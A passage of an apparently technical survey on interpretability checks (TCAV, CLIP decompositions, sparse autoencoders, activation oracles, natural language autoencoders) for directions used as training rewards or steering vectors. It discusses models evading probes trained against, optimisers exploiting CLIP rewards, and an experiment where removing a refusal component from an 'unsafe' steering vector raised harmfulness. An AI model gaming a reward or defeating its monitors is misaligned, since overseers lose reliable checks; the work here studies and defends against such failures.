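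Readability alone can't settle the dispute. In the frozen-probe runs, a new probe could read harmfulness as well as before, but the models still behaved harmfully. The team could see this because harmful answers are easy to recognise. For misbehaviour that leaves no clear trace in the output, a developer would need a detector that wasn't used in training, ideally one built with a different method and different data, and an independent way to confirm what it finds.

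## Interpretability checks of what a direction encodes

A designer can examine a direction before using it in a training objective. Available tools can find the inputs that score highest along the direction, measure how sensitive a network's output is to it, split it into simpler parts, or describe it in words.

### Nearest texts and images

The easiest check is to rank a collection of texts or images by their cosine with the direction and look at both ends of the list. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) did this with directions inside image classifiers. They built a direction for "CEO" from photographs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits. When they ranked pictures of neckties with a direction for "model women", the top three all showed women.

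Ranking a collection of images by their scores along a kneeling direction could reveal that close-ups of standing robots score higher than kneeling robots. But the ranking can only include images in the collection, and photo libraries have few half-crouching robots, so a designer should rank simulator frames too. Texts and images need separate rankings because of the modality gap.

### Concept activation vectors

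Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) to measure whether a network uses a concept when it makes a decision. To find out whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, an experimenter collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and records the activations for both at one layer. A linear classifier fitted to separate the two sets gives the concept activation vector v. For each zebra photograph x, the experimenter computes how fast the zebra score h would change if the activation f(x) moved slightly along v:

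S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV score = share of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0

A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. Any two sets of pictures produce some vector, so Kim and colleagues refitted the classifier, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. This test removed an apparent effect of dots on the zebra class at one layer.

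They also tested TCAV where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures that had a word written on them. The word always matched the picture for one network and was sometimes random for others. Each network's accuracy on pictures without words showed how much it depended on the writing, and the TCAV scores followed this closely. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, but for cucumbers some relied on the writing.

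A designer could apply the same method to a CLIP reward by using cos(s, g) as h. If moving an image's embedding in the "close to the camera" direction raises the reward for most images, the robot has an incentive to approach the camera.

A concept can pass this test and still have little effect on the class, because the score counts the signs of the effects and ignores their sizes. A concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture scores 1. The significance test doesn't solve this, because it can also pass a concept that scores barely above 0.5. If 500 runs had an average score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average would be 4.5 standard errors above 0.5, although the concept would favour the class in only 52% of pictures on average. The derivative also describes only a small step from existing pictures, whereas an optimiser can move much further.

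*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance of the vector due to the choice of random pictures falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of those pictures. The TCAV score can remain unstable however large N is, because sampling noise decides the sign of the sensitivity S where the concept has almost no effect. Averaging over several runs makes the score more stable.

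More random pictures can't correct a poor choice of concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier findings that vectors for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different datasets, and that they vary with the layer and the concept's position in the image. *ICON decomposition* (2026) adds that a concept's score includes contributions from correlated concepts. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) measures this overlap by computing the cosine between every pair of concept vectors. If the vectors for "kneeling" and "close to the camera" had a cosine of 0.6, a high score for one concept might be due to the other.

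Random controls are also useful for steering vectors, but they aren't enough. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares vectors built from multiple-choice answers, like those Braun studied, with five random vectors of the same length. With the original answer labels, the vectors had an average standardised effect of 4.94 after adjustment for the random ones, which a designer who used only those labels would have seen as a clear pass. With the labels reversed, the effect fell to zero. It should have persisted if the vectors encoded only the behaviour and reversed if they encoded only the label, so they probably mix the two.

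### Which parts of CLIP produce the score

In 2023, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt split CLIP's image embeddings according to where in the network and the image they come from. In the versions of CLIP that use transformers, the image encoder adds up the outputs of many attention heads, each of which collects information from patches of the image. Leaving out smaller terms and a rescaling,

s = Σₕ Σₚ cₕₚ, and so s · g = Σₕ Σₚ cₕₚ · g

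where cₕₚ is the contribution of head h from patch p. The similarity score splits in the same way. The researchers then searched for short texts whose embeddings explain most of the variation in each head's output, and found heads that deal mainly with shapes, colours or locations.

With this method, a designer could see whether a kneeling score comes from the robot's legs or from the floor. The sum is reliable, but the texts only summarise each head, and some heads have no clear role. A head that contributes little on ordinary images could contribute a lot on images that an optimiser finds.

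In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI examined single units of CLIP's image encoder and found "multimodal neurons", including one that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of the character and the written word "spider". This is probably because pictures of a thing and pictures of its name tend to have captions that use the same word, and CLIP's contrastive loss pulls both kinds of picture towards those captions. Goh and colleagues also showed that CLIP could classify an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" to it.

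Typographic exploits are a natural result of how CLIP learned, and a better-worded prompt won't remove them. A decomposition of ordinary photographs would miss the problem, because the same units respond to both the object and its name. The test set should include images that contain the target words but not the target.

### Sparse decompositions of CLIP embeddings

SpLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewrites a CLIP image embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of a few common words:

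s ≈ w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …, with every w at least 0 and most of them exactly 0

The method first subtracts average embeddings to reduce the modality gap. It might then break an image of the kneeling robot into "robot", "kneeling" and "floor". Each part already has a name, but a concept that isn't in the vocabulary is either lost or spread across other words.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from data, and someone has to name them afterwards. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP's image encoder and used them to improve classification. For each image, they amplified the active features by a factor γ, multiplied the resulting change by λ, and added it to the embedding. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 61.1% to 64.5% for one CLIP model and from 64.0% to 68.1% for another.

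This looks like evidence that the parts are meaningful, but the team's own derivation suggests otherwise. If b is approximately the average embedding, ε is the SAE's reconstruction error and α = λ(γ − 1), then before rescaling

new embedding = s + α(s − b) + αε

Apart from the error term, the method simply moves each image away from the average image, which needs no SAE.

In another experiment, replacing the embeddings with the SAE's reconstructions reduced one model's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 57% to between 31% and 39%, which shows how much an SAE can leave out. Chatzoudis and colleagues propose using the reconstruction error as a warning and switching to plain CLIP when the error is large. A designer who splits a direction into parts should likewise report how much of the direction the parts fail to reproduce.

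Parts that matter for reconstruction may not matter for the task. Using the true labels of similar images to choose which features to amplify raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by as much as 21 points. But a baseline that steered CLIP with the same labels gained 20 points, so the labels probably explain most of the improvement.

### Why ordinary SAEs misdescribe steering vectors

Giving a steering vector to an SAE trained on ordinary activations can produce a list of parts that has little to do with the vector. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The SAE computes

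parts = σ(Wv + b)

where v is the input, W and b are learned, and σ sets low values to zero. If v is zero, only b matters. The strongest part had a value of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for a vector of zeros, and most of the other leading parts were also the same.

The bias b dominates because steering vectors are much shorter than activations. Making the vector longer doesn't help, because b is there to offset a large component that all activations share, and subtracting one set of activations from another removes this component from the steering vector.

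An SAE of this kind also can't represent a reduction in a part. Of the parts that were active on either kind of prompt, 51% were stronger on the prompts without the target behaviour. The SAE gives such parts a value of zero, and may instead give a positive value to a part that points in a roughly opposite direction. For example, a rarely active part wrongly appeared in the list because it had a cosine of −0.82 with a part that the vector reduced.

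Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two sets of activations first and then subtracting the results. The same advice applies to using SpLiCE on the difference direction g − b. In the worked example in the first section, that direction included −0.2 of "robot in view". Decomposing g and b separately would reveal this penalty, which a decomposition of g − b with only positive weights would miss.

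### Taking an "unsafe" vector apart

Hiramatsu and colleagues trained a new SAE directly on activation differences. One of their steering vectors was the average difference between very unsafe and safe answers from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Another was the difference between medical research texts and ordinary instructions. They built both in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, at two layers in each model. The method has five steps:

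1. Match each activation from the first set of texts with its nearest neighbour from the second set, and subtract. This should cancel what comes from the word itself and leave the difference in context.
2. Train an SAE with 16 parts on these differences, with an average of four active at once.
3. Steer the model with each part and have GPT-5.4 name the change in its answers to ten general instructions.
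4. Have language-model judges decide whether each name is relevant to the first set of texts, and score how well steering produces the named effect on 128 new instructions.
5. Keep relevant parts that average more than 1 out of 2, then have several judges vote to remove duplicates.

Of the 128 parts from all eight combinations, 36 survived. The unsafe vector contained parts for hacking, explosives, human trafficking and emotional manipulation. It also contained parts that made the model describe a request as illegal or omit the requested details.

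The team tested these refusal-related parts by removing them. If v is the unsafe vector and r a refusal-related part, both of length 1, the edited vector is

v′ = v − (v · r) r

They rescaled the result to length 1 before steering. The table shows StrongREJECT scores, on which higher means more harmful.

| Model and depth | No steering | Unsafe vector | Refusal part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, halfway | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
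| Qwen, three quarters | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama, halfway | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama, three quarters | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The unsafe vector barely made the models more harmful, and removing the refusal part made a large difference in one of four cases. A second run with a different random seed gave similar scores at the halfway layers, 0.373 for Qwen and 0.106 for Llama. In that run, the judges found no refusal part at Llama's later layer.

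The unsafe vector may contain refusal because the unsafe examples include dangerous requests, and an activation recorded during the answer also depends on the request. The vector could therefore contain both the harmful answer and the model's usual reaction to such a request. A useful control would be to remove an unrelated part, such as the one for explosives, and see whether harmfulness rises as much as it does when the refusal part is removed.

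The parts also had more consistent effects than the original vectors. For each of 128 instructions, a judge named the main concept that steering introduced, and the team computed the average cosine similarity between these names. The surviving parts scored higher than the mean difference in seven of eight cases, for example 0.55 versus 0.19 for the unsafe vector halfway through Llama.

Filtering accounts for some of this advantage because it selects parts with consistent effects. To measure how much, the team put randomly chosen activation differences through the same filter. Thirteen passed, compared with 36 SAE parts, but the random differences that passed also beat the mean difference in five of the seven cases where there were any. The SAE parts did better than these random differences in six of those seven cases, so the SAE seems to contribute to the advantage too.

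Language models supplied the names, the scores, the filtering and the concepts used in the final comparison. Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels to check them against and don't report how often the judges agreed. The pushes were also large, about as long as a typical activation at the halfway layers, so the names may not describe what a smaller push would do. There is also no single correct list of parts. In one case, increasing the SAE from 16 parts to 128 raised the number that passed the filtering from 7 to 33, with finer distinctions between them.

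Despite these limits, the refusal experiment is better evidence than a list of labels, because the team used a label to predict a change in behaviour and then tested that prediction. Labels alone can mislead, as Xie found in the formatting experiments.

### Describing an activation in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training oracles on about a million examples. Training the one for Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on one high-end processor. A designer could give an oracle a steering vector and ask which concept the vector represents.

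Activation oracles' answers are hard to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text, without detecting anything about how the model processes it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracles don't indicate how certain their answers are, and cites a finding that about half of one set of free-text answers were too generic to check. Fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), so if an oracle doesn't mention deception, that is only weak evidence that there is none.

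Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z, and a reconstructor turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces

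‖h − ĥ‖²

and the finished versions recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in activations. In one case, the descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English prompt in Russian. They suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data.

The researchers also used an NLA to build a steering vector. While Claude was writing a rhyme, the NLA's description of its activation mentioned a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description with "mouse", put both versions through the reconstructor, and steered with the difference between the two results. This changed the rhyme about half the time, so the descriptions have some causal connection to the output.

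Steering vectors are differences between activations, but natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are trained only on single activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) tests whether NLAs can describe differences, using word analogies such as "king" − "man" + "woman". Across four models, the descriptions included the expected word 80 to 87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves, and almost never included the subtracted word. This is encouraging because a tool that ignored signs would be useless for steering vectors. But identifying a single word is much easier than identifying a concept such as honesty or altruism, and the NLAs did worse than the best existing methods at detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

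In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that successful reconstruction doesn't make a description true. A false sentence can identify an activation as well as a true one if the reconstructor has learned which activation goes with it.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are first trained on summaries written by Claude. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained one on deliberately false summaries instead. It recovered 68% of the variance, against 70% for a normal NLA, although a judge model rated 99.3% of its claims as implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were plausible. Both usually quoted the last token correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about that token still recovered 67%, so much of the reconstruction may depend on one correct detail. Claims from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 were plausible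 much more often, at 64% for themes but only 24% for details.

NLA descriptions can still contain information that a model doesn't give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B identified attributes such as a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of a few of a text's activations than from the text itself. This held for almost all of 32 ways of asking. The descriptions are therefore useful for suggesting what a direction might represent, particularly when a theme recurs, but steering or new data has to confirm it.

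### An ordered check for "a humanoid robot kneeling"

A designer who wants to use this direction as a reward could apply the tools in six steps, ordered from least to most effort. This sequence is a proposal, not an established procedure. The last column refers to the four claims from the first section: the direction tracks the concept, adding it produces the concept, adding it changes nothing else, and the inputs that maximise the score still show the concept.

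| Step | What to do | Warning sign | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List what lies near it | Rank captions and simulator frames separately | Standing robots or close-ups near the top | Tracks the concept |
| 2. Split it into parts | Decompose the task and baseline texts separately, then subtract | A large part for something other than kneeling, or a large remainder | Tracks the concept; suggests possible side effects |
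| 3. Score minimal pairs | Change one thing at a time in the same scene | A half-crouch beats a full kneel | Tracks the concept |
| 4. Compare with random directions | Repeat step 3 with many directions of the same length | Random directions separate the pairs about as well | Tracks the concept; for steering, produces it and changes nothing else |
| 5. Maximise it | Search over poses from many starting points | The best pose isn't a kneel | Maximising inputs show the concept |
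| 6. Repeat during training | Label new frames, especially the highest-scoring ones | High-scoring frames stop showing kneeling | Tracks the concept on new data; maximising inputs show it |

Minimal pairs are easy to make in a simulator because the designer can set the robot's joints directly. The set should include half-crouches and kneels at several distances from the camera. If the scene can contain writing, the set should also include a standing robot next to the word "kneeling". For text directions, Sammani and colleagues had a language model negate captions in varied ways so that their classifier wouldn't learn a single phrase.

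A comparison with random directions must use the size of the score difference as well as its sign. If kneeling shifts the embedding in the same direction in all 100 pairs, half of all random directions will rank every pair correctly. Suppose the two images in a pair have embeddings 0.2 apart in a space of 768 dimensions. A random direction of length 1 typically separates them by 0.2/√768, or about 0.007. If the kneeling text separates them by 0.02, its separation is almost three times as large. Directions for related texts, such as "a humanoid robot crouching", are a harder and more useful comparison.

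The claims that adding a direction produces the concept and changes nothing else apply to an honesty vector, but not to a plain CLIP reward, which never adds its direction to anything. To test them, the designer would steer with the honesty vector and with random vectors of the same length, then compare their effects on honesty and on unrelated behaviour such as refusals.

In step 5, the search should vary the robot's joint angles and position instead of inverting CLIP pixel by pixel. This is closer to what training will do, though it can miss exploits that take a long sequence of movements.

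Training may find those, so step 6 matters even if everything else goes well. If a designer labels 50 randomly chosen high-scoring frames and all of them show kneeling, the error rate among high-scoring frames could still be as high as about 6% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The labels should stay out of the reward, since otherwise they stop being an independent check. A designer who rewards probe readings from the network being trained also has to allow for changes in the network, for example by refitting the probes.

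### Checks followed by training

Several studies from earlier sections carried out part of this sequence before training against a score. Huang and colleagues' tests on altered videos correctly predicted that their agents would do badly, and Lee and colleagues' tests on recorded videos predicted well which judges would produce better agents. But tests before training predicted poorly how Wong and colleagues' monitors would perform, and the EPIC distance did not predict the sudden jump in Rocamonde and colleagues' kneeling results.

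These studies tested scores on examples without first splitting the direction into parts. To find out whether splitting helps, researchers could split a set of directions, write down the exploit they expect from each, and then train against all of them. Comparing the predictions with the exploits that appear would show whether splitting a direction is more informative than a simple test on minimal pairs.
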